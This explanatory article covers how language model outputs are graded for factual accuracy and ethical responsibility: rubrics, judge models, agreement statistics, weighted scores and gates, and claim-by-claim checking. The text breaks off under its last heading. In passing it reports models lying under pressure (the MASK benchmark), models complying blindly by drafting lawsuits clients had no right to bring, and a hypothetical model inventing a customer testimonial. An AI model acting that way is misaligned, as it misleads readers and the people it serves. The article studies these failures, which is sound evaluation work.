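# Scoring language model outputs for ethical responsibility and factual accuracy

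## What it means to grade a text with criteria

Companies use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write emails, summaries, proposals, reports and advice, and somebody then has to decide whether the result is fit to send. A common method is to list the properties the text should have, called criteria, and score the text on each. The criteria often include "factual accuracy" and "ethical responsibility". The grader, which assigns the scores, can be a person, an ordinary computer program, or a second language model, called a judge model.

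Judge models came into use because human grading is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), the first systematic study of the approach, gave that reason and added that older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference answer, work badly on open-ended questions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI test of AI systems on office work across 44 occupations, shows how much time expert grading can take. Its graders spent over an hour on average on each comparison. With nine comparisons per task and 220 tasks, that comes to roughly 2,000 hours of professional time for every model tested. The London Stock Exchange Group's primer *Judging AI with AI* argues that in finance, the experts who could check the text already have too much to do. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et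 al., 2025) counts low cost and easy scaling among the assumptions that the field still has to examine.

### From prompt to mark

Suppose a software company asks a language model for a sales email about its invoicing product, Tallyman, and gets this:

> Dear Ms Lindqvist, Tallyman costs $49 per user per month. Firms that switch to it cut their invoicing time by 40%. "It paid for itself in six weeks," says Tom Beck, operations manager at Harrow Freight. Could we speak on Thursday?

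The task prompt is the company's request, together with any documents it attached. To grade the email, the company also needs a rubric, which is a set of criteria with their scales and instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe their open-source grading software in *Autorubric*. They take their definition of a rubric from educational testing, where a rubric pairs each criterion with descriptions of the levels of performance. An anchor is a description of what earns a given mark. A criterion can ask for a yes or no (does the email state a price?), a place on an ordered scale (how persuasive is it, from 1 to 5?) or an unordered category (is it too short, too long or about right?).

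A judge model receives the grading criteria and the text to be graded in one long instruction. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) prints a complete example that follows the protocol of BiGGen-Bench, a public test. It contains the original request, the response, a reference answer that would deserve full marks, and an anchor for every mark from 1 to 5. It also tells the judge to disregard general impressions, write out its reasoning before settling on a mark, and keep the 5 for responses with no notable flaw. The judge returns a whole-number mark and its stated reasoning. This reasoning helps anyone who later audits the marks, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review.

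Graders usually combine the marks on separate criteria into one score. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes the standard calculation. A judge decides whether the text meets each criterion, because no program can compute the answer from a criterion in plain language. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Suppose the Tallyman rubric has five yes/no criteria, with clarity, tone and length worth one point each and accuracy and ethics worth two each. An email that gives the wrong price but meets every criterion except accuracy earns 5 points out of 7, or 0.71, so a company that sends every email scoring above 0.7 would send it.

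A gate is a criterion that fails the whole text if the text does not meet it, however high the other marks are. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* allows for a weighted total with a threshold, a rule that every grader must pass the work, or a mixture of both.

### What each grader has to go on

The example also involves facts that a reader can't learn from the email. The price list attached to the task prompt gives the price as $49, but the company raised it to $59 last week. A trial did find a 40% saving, but the product sheet attached to the prompt doesn't include it. Tom Beck is a real customer, but he never said the sentence attributed to him.

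A rule-based program compares strings of characters. It can check the email's dollar figure against the price list, where the email passes, or against the live price database, where it fails. It can also search a file of approved customer quotations for Beck's sentence. Anthropic describes such checks as fast, cheap and reproducible but brittle. For example, a search for "$49" misses "forty-nine dollars".

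A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into fixed categories. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) use one that estimates the probability that an answer follows from a reference text. It labels the answer as hallucinated (containing invented content) if that probability is below 0.5. With the price list and product sheet as reference, a classifier of this kind should pass the price and flag both the 40% and the quotation. It cannot distinguish between those two, because it flags true statements missing from the reference as well as false ones.

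In reference-free grading, the judge model gets no verified answer or source. Zheng and colleagues' default prompt for single answers works this way. It supplies the question and the answer, then asks for a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10 that covers accuracy, helpfulness, depth, creativity and other qualities. For Tallyman, the judge has only the email and its training data, which cannot include last week's price. It can notice that the 40% has no source, but it cannot check whether Beck spoke.

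Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets a judge answer "cannot assess" in such a case, and the user chooses how to score that answer. The email scores 5 out of 5 if the company skips the accuracy criterion, but 5 out of 7 if it counts the criterion as zero.

The usefulness of a reference depends largely on what kind of document it is. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prints a judge prompt for summaries that supplies the source document and one sentence, requires support in the source for every factual claim, and tells the judge to fail the sentence when in doubt. Under those instructions, the price passes and the other two claims fail. The reference answer in the BiGGen-Bench prompt is instead a sample of top-quality work, and a sample sales email may contain none of the facts needed to check this one. LSEG also notes that, in practice, the judge usually runs after the system that wrote the text and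 may have access to only part of the data that system used, particularly when the data are confidential.

The human experts in GDPval received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. A well-supplied judge model gets about the same material but lacks the experts' years in the occupation. People have a larger advantage when the assignment lets them consult other sources. The annotators who worked for Valjakka and colleagues compared each answer with the reference first, and could turn to outside sources if the reference didn't settle a claim. Someone grading the Tallyman email under the same rules could call the sales department about the price and Harrow Freight about the quotation. A judge model with access to the live price database would also catch the price, so part of the human advantage comes from access to information.

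### Truth, support and honesty

"Accuracy" can mean that a statement is true, that the evidence supplied bears it out, or that the writer believes it. The first two already come apart in the email. The price has support and is false. The 40% is true and has no support. (Researchers often write "faithfulness" for support by a source.)

Valjakka and colleagues define the difference formally, with R as the reference and c as any single claim in an answer. Under the support standard, an answer fails if it contains any c that R does not entail. Under the factual correctness standard, it fails only if R contradicts some c or some c is a specific, checkable statement that is false. The two standards give the same result for a correct answer with no added detail, a correct answer with a false detail added, and an answer that contradicts the reference. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail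 that the reference lacks, which fails on support but passes on factual correctness.

The $49 claim is the reverse case, a false claim that the source supports. Some definitions exclude this case. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) sorts sentences by whether a source document contradicts them or outside knowledge supports them, and it assumes that the document and outside knowledge never conflict. This assumption is reasonable for summaries of news stories but much less so for price lists, which go out of date.

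*Orbit AI* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from company documents, uses "correct" in yet another sense, to mean that the response contains the expected answer. A response stating that evidence is missing can then be faithful but incorrect, if the question did have an answer. LSEG advises scoring faithfulness and correctness separately, which at least shows which one a text has failed.

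Honesty depends on whether the writer believes the statement. A salesperson who knows the price has risen but still quotes the old price of $49 is lying, while a model that quotes $49 from an outdated price list is mistaken, even if their emails are identical. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that the receiver take it as true, and inaccuracy as having a false belief. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) similarly distinguishes stating what one believes from stating what is objectively true.

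To measure honesty, Ren and colleagues first need to know what a model believes. They ask it the same factual question three times in neutral terms, add indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and treat a consistent answer as the belief. They then compare that belief with what the model writes when pressured to say something false. Whether a language model has beliefs in any fuller sense is disputed, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Either way, the measurement requires access to the writer, so a grader who has only the finished email cannot make it. A mark for "honesty" from that grader probably reflects tone, hedging or plausibility.

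### Harm, fairness, disclosure and duty

"Ethical responsibility" covers at least as wide a mix of qualities. One is the harm people could suffer if the reader acts on the text or someone misuses it. The Tallyman email might cost Ms Lindqvist's firm some money, while three similar sentences about a medicine might do a patient far greater harm.

To grade fairness, a grader judges whether the writer gives the same treatment to people who have the same claim to it. A single email can insult a group, but unequal treatment often becomes visible only when someone compares many texts. If the model offered $49 to some firms and $59 to others based on the apparent ethnicity of the recipient's name, each email might look fine by itself.

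Disclosure covers what the reader needs to know to judge the text, such as that Harrow Freight gets the software free or that the 40% comes from the company's own trial. A grader can detect that these facts are missing only if it already has them.

A writer's duties also depend on their role. Most people accept that a seller may leave the buyer to look up rival products. But a financial adviser who left a client to look up the alternatives, and recommended whatever paid the best commission, would be doing something wrong even if every sentence were true. So the grader needs to know who is writing to whom, and in what role.

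The two criteria also overlap. An invented quotation is false, and it wrongs both the reader and Tom Beck, so a text can lose marks under both criteria for one fault. A weighted sum doesn't account for this overlap because, as ExecRubrics notes, it assumes that the criteria contribute independently.

Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a scheme from the social sciences that moves from a broad background concept to a precise definition, then to a scoring procedure, and finally to the scores. A rubric that consists only of "ethical responsibility, 1 to 5" skips the definition, so each grader has to supply one.

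### Counting errors and agreement

A grader might check 100 emails, 10 of which contain a false price, and flag 12, including 8 of the 10 faulty ones. Its recall, the share of faulty texts that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of sound texts that it flags, is 4 out of 90, or about 4.4%. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are faulty, is 8 out of 12, or about 67%.

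Precision depends heavily on how common the fault is. If the same grader checks 1,000 emails, 10 of which contain a false price, with the same recall and false positive rate, it flags 8 faulty emails and 44 sound ones, so its precision drops to 15%.

All of these rates require someone to know which texts are faulty. Where nobody does, researchers often compare graders with one another, and the obvious measure, the percentage of texts on which they agree, can mislead badly. Suppose two judges each flag 5 texts out of 100 and have one flagged text in common:

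| | Judge B flags | Judge B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge A passes | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 92 texts, which sounds excellent. But 91 of those are texts that both let through, and two graders who rarely flag anything will agree on most texts whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

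Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, calculate expected agreement by imagining that each judge tosses a weighted coin that comes up "flag" as often as that judge flags texts. Both judges would then flag the same text with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, for an expected agreement of 0.905. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these judges agree only slightly more often than their low flagging rates would produce by chance.

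Vanbelle and colleagues give an example in which two obstetricians read 20 fetal heart traces. One calls 6 abnormal, and the other calls those 6 and 3 others abnormal. They agree on 85% of the traces, less than the two judges do, yet their kappa is 0.69, because abnormal readings are common enough that they would agree only 52% of the time by chance.

The same authors recommend measuring agreement on the positive cases, here the flags, separately. For the two judges, this is the number of shared flags divided by the average number of flags each gave, 1 out of 5, or 20%. Kappa and positive agreement both measure how much two graders agree, not whether either is right. Two judges who checked the email against the old price list would agree on the $49 and both be wrong. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, is calculated as if the graders shared one overall rate of flagging,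 with a small correction for sample size. On the 100 texts above, it also comes to about 0.16.

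## How graders word the two criteria, and a study that applied them to office tasks

Two rubrics can both contain a criterion called "accuracy" and still lead to opposite marks for the Tallyman email. The wording determines which errors count, how much each one lowers the mark and what the grader compares the text with. The wording of ethics criteria differs even more, and so do the rules for combining the marks.

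### Accuracy with a source and without one

Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, proposes a rubric for investment-banking documents such as bond summaries and company profiles. It has seven criteria, each marked from 0 to 5. Factual accuracy has an anchor for every mark:

| Mark | Anchor for factual accuracy, in short |
|---|---|
| 0 | The text invents a company, a financial instrument or an attribution |
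| 1 | A substantive claim is materially wrong, such as the name of the issuer |
| 2 | The text has several minor errors, or one that distorts how a reader understands it |
| 3 | The text has one minor slip, which a reviewer would catch on a routine read |
| 4 | The substantive claims are right, though a secondary detail may be off |
| 5 | Every claim the grader checked is right |

These anchors rank errors by seriousness. One invented attribution lowers a text's score to 0, while several small slips lower it only to 2. A grader who counted errors would rank the text with several slips lower.

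Ahuja's judge model is given the source document, and "accuracy" means agreement with it, so Tallyman's $49 would pass if the source was the old price list. Two neighbouring criteria cover other factual faults. The score for numerical consistency drops to 0 if a figure is materially wrong, and the score for source discipline drops for any claim the source doesn't support, even a true one. The email's 40% saving could therefore lose marks for source discipline but not for accuracy. The invented quotation deserves a 0 for accuracy, but a judge given only a price list and a product sheet can't distinguish it from a real quotation that nobody attached.

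One of Ahuja's examples shows why the separation is useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the terms of a $3 billion bond issue by HCA, an American hospital company. The same model, prompted separately as the judge, gave the result 5 on six criteria and 4 on source discipline. It deducted the point because the output gave the price at which investors could sell the bonds back after a takeover as "typically 101%", a figure that was not in the prospectus excerpt. The figure may well be right. With a single accuracy criterion, the judge would have had to ignore the addition or call it an error.

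The top anchor doesn't specify how many claims the grader must check. The models in Ahuja's tests also worked from only about 6,000 tokens (perhaps 4,500 words) of each document, mostly its opening pages. A text could earn a 5 for accuracy even if page 90 of the prospectus contradicted it. Ahuja names this shortening of the documents as the biggest threat to applying the scores outside the test.

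The "factuality" prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is worded much more loosely. It also uses a scale from 0 to 5, but describes only the two ends. A response that contains accurate, verifiable information scores 5, and one that includes inaccuracies or unsupported claims scores 0. The judge sees only the response, without any source or the request that led to it.

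The Tallyman email fits both descriptions. It contains accurate, verifiable information (the 40%), but also a wrong price and an invented quotation. The prompt doesn't specify whether that makes it a 5, a 0 or something in between, and it doesn't treat an invented quotation as worse than a wrong date. An email that makes no factual claims fits neither description. Since the judge can only compare the text with what it learned in training, the prompt probably favours statements that sound specific and checkable. It also gives 0.75 as an example of the answer format, which is near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 5 but looks like a good mark on a scale from 0 to 1.

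Maia Polo and colleagues used this prompt in a search for the properties of a response that explain why judge models and people give different marks. Factuality was one of the 47 properties they started with, along with others such as length and emotional tone. They did not use the prompt to decide whether a text was fit to send, and a company that did would be relying on it much more heavily.

### Ethics as reasons covered and as professional norms

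Few rubrics describe what an ethics score of 2 or 4 looks like. Two recent tests avoid the problem by listing specific points in advance and having a judge model count how many the text covers.

*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asks models what they would do in 10,000 everyday dilemmas written in Chinese. In one, a dealer's pesticides have polluted the rivers and poisoned villagers. The government is about to ban the products, but the dealer's father opposes any change and rival dealers threaten a boycott. Each dilemma comes with four possible actions. For each action, human annotators list about 13 points that a well-reasoned answer might mention, grouped under consequences, justification, risk, responsibility and feasibility.

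A judge model first picks every action that the answer is consistent with. It then counts the listed points that the answer covers:

score for one action = points covered / points listed × 100

If the answer fits more than one action, the final score is a weighted average. The action that the annotators consider closest to widely shared values has a weight of 1.5, and the others each have a weight of 1. Suppose an answer fits two actions, covering 8 of the preferred action's 13 points (a score of 61.5) and 6 of the other action's 12 points (a score of 50). Its final score is (1.5 × 61.5 + 50) / 2.5, or 56.9.

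This rewards an answer for covering many sides of a problem. It does much less to reward the right choice, because the weight cancels out when an answer fits only one action. An answer that commits to the preferred action and covers 60% of its points scores 1.5 × 60 / 1.5, or 60. An answer that commits to giving in to the boycott and covers 80% of the points for doing so scores 80. The authors say that higher scores reflect more complete coverage, not only more correct stances. When they varied the weight from 1.1 to 1.9, the ranking of the eight models they tested held, and no model's score moved by as much as one point. They take this as evidence that the result is robust, but it also shows how little the ethical preference affects the score.

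A longer answer also has more chances to mention a listed point, and a good answer can fall outside the list. Hao and colleagues looked at 100 answers that fitted none of the four actions and found that 62 turned to the police, the courts or another formal channel. They describe this as avoiding risk and passing on responsibility. Sometimes it is, but somebody who learns that villagers are drinking poisoned water arguably should call the authorities, and this scoring method gives no points for that.

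*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal work under Chinese law, ties the points more closely to each case. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each of its 850 questions, with about 12,500 items in total. One of the six dimensions behind the items is "Professional Norms & Compliance", defined only as adherence to legal and ethical standards. That definition alone would give a grader very little guidance, so the items for each case have to supply the detail.

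Such detail can change the score, as it did in a case about a couple who divorced on paper to qualify for buying a home, went on living together, and later disputed who owned some lottery winnings. A judge without the case rubric gave a model's well-written answer 76.5 points out of 80. A judge with the rubric, which showed what the answer should contain, gave it 49 because it never mentioned why the couple had divorced, gave an incomplete legal argument and left out a statute on dividing shared property.

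Shi and colleagues also mark models down for what they call "blind compliance". Some models drafted a lawsuit that the client had no right to bring, or addressed it to the wrong court, because the client asked them to. A good lawyer would have raised the problem first. Most rubrics for office text reward following instructions, so the same draft could score high on relevance and completeness.

The final score on PLAWBENCH is points earned divided by points available. A rubric for a legal document has about 23 items. If all the items carried equal points and a draft failed only the one on ethics, it would score 22/23, or 96%, even if it helped the client hide money from a court. Shi and colleagues have penalty rules for legal documents, and a severe enough penalty can prevent this result. For example, a rule that cancelled every point for helping with a fraud would reduce the draft's score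 to zero.

### Averages, weights and gates

The same arithmetic applies to any rubric that averages its marks. If a text scores 10 on nine criteria and 1 on accuracy, its average is (9 × 10 + 1) / 10, or 9.1. Someone who sees only the average may think the text is excellent.

A company can solve the problem by giving accuracy more weight, but only if the weight is large. If accuracy carries a share w of the total weight, the text scores 10 − 9w, which is still 8.65 when w is 15%. To bring the score below 8, the company would have to put more than 22% of the weight on accuracy, and every other criterion where failure could ruin a text would need a similar share.

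Ahuja suggests different weights for different kinds of work. When a model extracts terms from a prospectus, numerical consistency counts for 25% of the score and factual accuracy for 20%. When it drafts a memo, those shares fall to 5% and 15%, while source discipline and usefulness count for 20% each. These weights come from professional experience, not data. Ahuja says the most rigorous way to set them is to record which texts real reviewers accept or reject, then calculate which marks best predict those decisions. This would tie the weights to real decisions, but it would also reproduce whatever the reviewers tend to overlook.

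For high-stakes work, Ahuja also requires a text to average at least 4.0 out of 5, with no criterion below 3. A bond summary that names the wrong issuer but is otherwise perfect would get a 1 for accuracy and a 5 on each of the other six criteria. It would average 4.43 but still fail because its accuracy score is below 3.

Ahuja's own results include a less extreme case. When the models wrote company profiles, the main judge's scores across the seven criteria averaged 4.00 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.05 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so both reached the threshold. But both models averaged only 2.67 on usefulness for decisions, so both would fail if the gate applied to these averages.

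Gates can also reject sound texts by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a sound text on each criterion 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent. With seven gated criteria, a sound text has a 0.95^7, or about 70%, chance of passing them all, so the company would reject about three sound texts in ten. This is a reason to gate only the criteria on which a failure should stop the text.

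The thresholds also depend on the judge. Ahuja had four judge models mark the same 104 texts, and GPT-5.5 was on average 0.7 points stricter than Sonnet 4.6. A text that gets 4.3 from Sonnet 4.6 could easily get 3.6 from GPT-5.5. Ahuja warns that scores are comparable only when they come from the same judge, which is hard to reconcile with recommending a fixed threshold of 4.0. A company that wants a threshold should set it for the judge it uses.

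A gate can catch only faults that the judge marked down, so a false price that scores 10 for accuracy passes every threshold. A gate also can't enforce a duty that the rubric leaves out. Ahuja points out that a passing score doesn't mean a document has cleared compliance, because none of the seven criteria covers whether the model used confidential information that the banker had no right to see.

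### Eleven models on ten office tasks

In *Sustainability via LLM Right-sizing*, Haase, Mendling and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of criteria to ordinary business text. They wanted to know when a smaller model, which a company can run on its own hardware, is good enough for office work.

The study, dated April 2025, covered eleven models, all old by today's standards. Five were proprietary: GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Anyone can download the other six: Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5, Mistral Nemo and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

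Each model did ten tasks, for a total of 110 outputs. Four tasks involved condensing information by summarising a dense editorial policy, turning jumbled notes into meeting minutes, pulling the goals and deadlines out of a long email, and building a table comparing products. Another four involved planning: a daily schedule, a project proposal, a to-do list for an event and a presentation. In the last two, the model wrote a formal and an informal email about the same situation and rewrote a convoluted paragraph in three tones. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no refinement of the prompts, to imitate how an ordinary employee uses these systems.

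Three judge models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, marked every output on ten criteria from 1 (poor) to 10 (excellent). They did not know which model had written it. All three were also among the eleven models under test, so each of them marked its own work along with everyone else's. The table gives the authors' explanation of each criterion in brief, the lowest and highest average that any model received from GPT-4o, and a test of whether the models differed:

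| Criterion | Explanation | Range of model averages | F(10,99) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Practical value for the user | 8.05–9.50 | 3.48 | < .001 |
| Relevance | Fit with the question and inputs | 8.50–9.70 | 3.22 | .001 |
| Completeness | Covers all that is necessary | 8.25–9.25 | 2.21 | .023 |
| Clarity | Coherent and readable | 8.35–9.30 | 2.47 | .011 |
| Tone | Suits the audience | 8.80–9.70 | 2.65 | .007 |
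| Accuracy | Facts are correct | 8.55–9.40 | 2.79 | .004 |
| Hallucination freeness | No invented or misleading content | 9.15–9.95 | 1.71 | .089 |
| Ethical bias | Inclusive, non-discriminatory content | 9.70–9.85 | 0.08 | 1.000 |
| Political bias | No political slant or agenda | 9.75–9.85 | 0.08 | 1.000 |
| Censorship | No excessive filtering or withholding | 9.80–9.95 | 0.10 | 1.000 |

The authors call the accuracy and hallucination criteria "factual integrity". The two overlap, since an invented fact is usually also incorrect, and an output that makes few factual claims can do well on both. The hallucination criterion also includes misleading content, which differs from invention because a writer can mislead with true statements. It is unclear what accuracy means for the planning tasks, since a to-do list for an event can be sensible or foolish but contains few facts that a grader could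 check.

The last three criteria make up "ethical and social responsibility". A higher mark means less of what the criterion names, so a 10 for "ethical bias" means that the judge found none. The full explanation of that criterion is "Presence of inclusive, non-discriminatory content". Taken literally, this would penalise meeting minutes that never mention inclusion. The marks are so high that GPT-4o must have scored the absence of discrimination instead.

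The censorship criterion rewards a model for not withholding content, which is reasonable for harmless office work, where refusals waste time. But a model that declined to invent a customer testimonial could lose marks for censorship, and no other criterion on the list would clearly offset the loss.

These criteria leave out much of what people ordinarily mean by ethical responsibility. They don't cover whether acting on the text could harm someone, whether it reveals confidential information, undisclosed conflicts of interest, or the duties that come with a role. For example, minutes that repeated an employee's medical details could still receive three 10s.

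### How far the marks can be trusted

Haase and colleagues describe a fixed evaluation prompt but do not print it in the article. They also do not make clear whether the judges saw the source material for each task, though their explanation of relevance mentions "the question and inputs", which hints that the judges did. If the judges did not see it, the accuracy marks mostly measure how plausible the outputs sounded.

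The authors also say that a strong model will tend to accept text that resembles its own answers and knowledge, and they treat this as the basis of the method. If so, the scores partly measure resemblance to the judge. As a judge, GPT-4o ranked itself first or joint first on nine of the ten criteria. The authors checked for favouritism and found that GPT-4o did not rate itself disproportionately higher than the other two judges rated it. This makes simple self-preference less likely, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by the judges, since two of the three came from OpenAI.

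The three judges agreed poorly. The authors measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from differences between the texts rather than from disagreement among the judges. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The result was below .50, which the authors call bad agreement. They then based their main results on GPT-4o's marks alone, because earlier research had found GPT-4o close to human judgement and the other two judges gave very high marks to almost everything.

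Those are reasons to distrust the other two, but they don't show that GPT-4o was right about these 110 outputs, which no human marked. The high marks may also partly explain the low ICC. When nearly every text gets a 9 or a 10, the marks vary little from text to text, so even small disagreements between judges make up a large part of the variation.

The missing anchors also make the scores hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9.16 out of 10 overall, yet the authors generally do not recommend it for office tasks. Phi-4 scored 8.98, and they consider it a viable choice where cost or local control matters most. Both recommendations may be sensible, but a reader could not have predicted either from the scores.

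Of the five criteria for facts and ethics, only accuracy clearly separated the models. With ten separate tests, a cautious analyst would want p to be below .005, and the result for accuracy, .004, just meets that standard. It shows that GPT-4o gave some models higher accuracy marks than others, but not necessarily that those models were more accurate. The published averages for accuracy and usefulness have a correlation of about 0.91 across the eleven models. Better models may be better at both, or GPT-4o's overall assessment of each text may have influenced every mark.

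The authors list several limitations. Each model had one attempt per task, which may understate what it can do with better prompting. The statistical tests used only GPT-4o's judgments, which may have biases or blind spots, so the authors recommend human raters or several judges for future work. They did not measure energy use or speed directly. They call their argument about what is "good enough" exploratory and do not claim that any single score is the threshold.

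### Three explanations for near-perfect ethics marks

Marks on the three ethics criteria are so close to the maximum that they cannot separate better texts from worse ones (a ceiling effect). The lowest average for ethical bias was 9.70 out of 10.

A ceiling effect also distorts any average that includes the affected criteria. If all ten criteria count equally, GPT-4o averages 9.64 and DeepSeek-R1 averages 8.98, a gap of 0.66. Without the three ethics criteria, the gap grows to 0.92. Ethics makes up 30% of the first average, but it mainly raises every model's score and barely helps rank them. The imaginary text with nine 10s and a 1 for accuracy would average 9.1, which is higher than the ten-criterion averages of four of the eleven models.

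Haase and colleagues conclude that most models, including the small ones, have reached a "robust baseline" in avoiding inappropriate or misleading content, probably because of safety training. They describe the four weakest models as "limited but safe". This could be true, since all eleven models came from established developers and it would be surprising if one of them had used a slur in a project proposal.

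But the tasks may have given the models no occasion to fail. Extracting deadlines from an email, for example, offers little opportunity to discriminate against anyone. None of the ten tasks, as the paper describes them, involves a request to deceive a customer, a conflict of interest or advice that could injure someone. A model that would invent Tom Beck's testimonial had no opportunity to do so in these tasks, and its meeting minutes would look as harmless as those of a model that wouldn't.

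Tests with harder situations and more specific items produce a much wider spread of scores. On PLAWBENCH, the overall scores of 24 models ranged from 36% to 70%. A version of GPT-4o, the top model in the office study, came last. PLAWBENCH mostly measures legal skill, so this ranking is not evidence that GPT-4o behaves unethically. Together, the two results show that a model can score nearly perfectly on easy tasks with general criteria and poorly on hard tasks with detailed ones.

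The third possibility is that some outputs had ethical faults that GPT-4o could not detect. A judge reading one text at a time will often miss unequal treatment and withheld content. It may also give a 9 or 10 whenever nothing looks wrong.

F compares how far apart the models' averages are with how much each model's own marks vary from task to task. If the models were equally good and all the marks were independent, F would usually be close to 1. For accuracy it was 2.79, so the averages were further apart than chance would easily explain. For ethical bias it was 0.08. Independent marks would produce a value that low in fewer than one in 2,000 studies, so chance is very unlikely to explain why the averages were so close together.

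The most likely explanation is that the ethics marks depended on the task, not the model. This is an inference from the published figures, not a finding of the study. Suppose GPT-4o gave every model a 10 on nine tasks and an 8 on the tenth. Each model's marks would vary from task to task, but every model would average 9.8, and F would be 0. The real figures look similar. F and the averages imply that a model's marks for ethical bias typically varied by about half a point between tasks. If that variation had been independent for each model, the highest and lowest of the eleven averages should have been about half a point apart, but they were 0.15 apart.

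A ceiling effect alone would not produce this pattern. If GPT-4o had mostly given 10s and scattered its deductions at random, F would still have been around 1. The study's analysis of overall scores also fits the inference, since the task explained 42% of the variation and the model 26%.

This affects how to interpret the "robust baseline". If every output had been free of bias and GPT-4o had recognised it, all the marks should have been 10. Instead, GPT-4o deducted about a quarter of a point on average, apparently on the same tasks whichever model wrote the text. The source material for one task may have contained something slanted that every model repeated, or GPT-4o may habitually give certain kinds of document a 9. In either case, we can learn almost nothing from the deductions about how the models differ in ethical conduct.

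It also weakens the claim about invented content. The study groups hallucination freeness with the ethics criteria because its p-value, .089, is above the usual cut-off of .05. But the models' average scores on it ranged from 9.15 for Llama 3.3 to 9.95 for GPT-4o, more than five times the range for ethical bias. The test also counted differences between tasks as random noise, which makes differences between models harder to detect. Comparing the models task by task might well have found a difference.

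The published marks don't show which of the three explanations is right. It could help to add faults, such as a discriminatory sentence or a colleague's medical details, to some of the 110 outputs and have GPT-4o mark them again. If the marks stayed around 9.75, GPT-4o would be missing the added faults. If they fell sharply, the next step would be to give the models tasks more likely to elicit bad behavior.

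## Checking a text's claims and citations one by one

In the office study, GPT-4o gave each output a single accuracy mark. A 9 didn't show which statement had lowered the score, or whether GPT-4o had checked any of the statements. A grader can instead split a text into claims, look for evidence on each one and calculate a score from the results. This takes much longer, but anyone who doubts the score can see which claims failed and why.

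### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose a language model writes this update for people who have invested in Harrow Freight:

> Harrow Freight's revenue reached $84 million in 2025. It opened depots in Leeds and Rotterdam and hired 60 drivers. It renewed its contract with Marlow, its largest customer, until 2028. It sold its Hull warehouse in March. Fuel costs fell by 4% and complaints fell by a fifth. It was a remarkable year.

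The grader begins by splitting the text into claims. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of how well models do this, prompts the model to write one claim per line, separate statements joined by "and", and keep every name and number. The second sentence of the update then becomes three claims, one for each depot and one for the drivers.

Each claim also has to make sense alone. Someone who reads only "It sold its Hull warehouse in March" can't tell which company or year it refers to, so the grader rewrites it as "Harrow Freight sold its Hull warehouse in March 2025". The year is a guess, and if the sale happened in March 2026, shortly before the update went out, the grader has turned a true statement into a false one.

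Next, the grader sets aside anything that evidence can't settle, such as the opinion that it was a remarkable year. The other five sentences contain ten checkable claims. The company's records support eight of them: the two depots, the 60 drivers, the renewal, its end date, Marlow's position as largest customer, the warehouse sale and the fall in fuel costs. The records contradict the revenue figure, because the accounts give $48 million. The records contain nothing about complaints, so the grader leaves that claim undecided.

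Some systems use more labels. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, separates supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual claims, but counts only the first kind as supported. The usual score is:

support score = supported claims / checkable claims

The update scores 8/10, or 0.8. That sounds respectable for a text that overstates the company's revenue by 75%.

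The score also depends on choices unrelated to the facts. If the grader leaves out the undecided claim, the score rises to 8/9, or 0.89. If the writer adds ten trivial true claims, the score becomes 18/20, or 0.9. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) labels whole sentences instead, to avoid errors from splitting them badly into claims, and a sentence fails if any part of it is contradicted or inconclusive. Under that rule, three of the update's five sentences pass, so it scores 0.6.

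No version of the score shows that the revenue claim was the one that failed. A company can fix this by deciding in advance which claims are critical, such as the revenue, and making each one a gate. Huang and colleagues similarly chose claims by importance and risk when they had experts check long research reports, so that the experts spent their time on the errors that mattered most.

The support score also ignores whatever the text leaves out. To measure omissions, somebody has to list the facts that the reader needs before the grading starts:

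coverage = needed facts stated correctly / needed facts

Perhaps investors need to know the revenue, the profit, the debt, the state of the largest contract and any changes to the company's sites. The update gets the contract and the sites right, gives the wrong revenue and omits the profit and the debt, so its coverage is 2/5, or 0.4. An update that reported only the Leeds depot would have a perfect support score but very poor coverage. A text with full marks on both measures can still deceive readers by how it arranges true statements.

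### How splitting goes wrong

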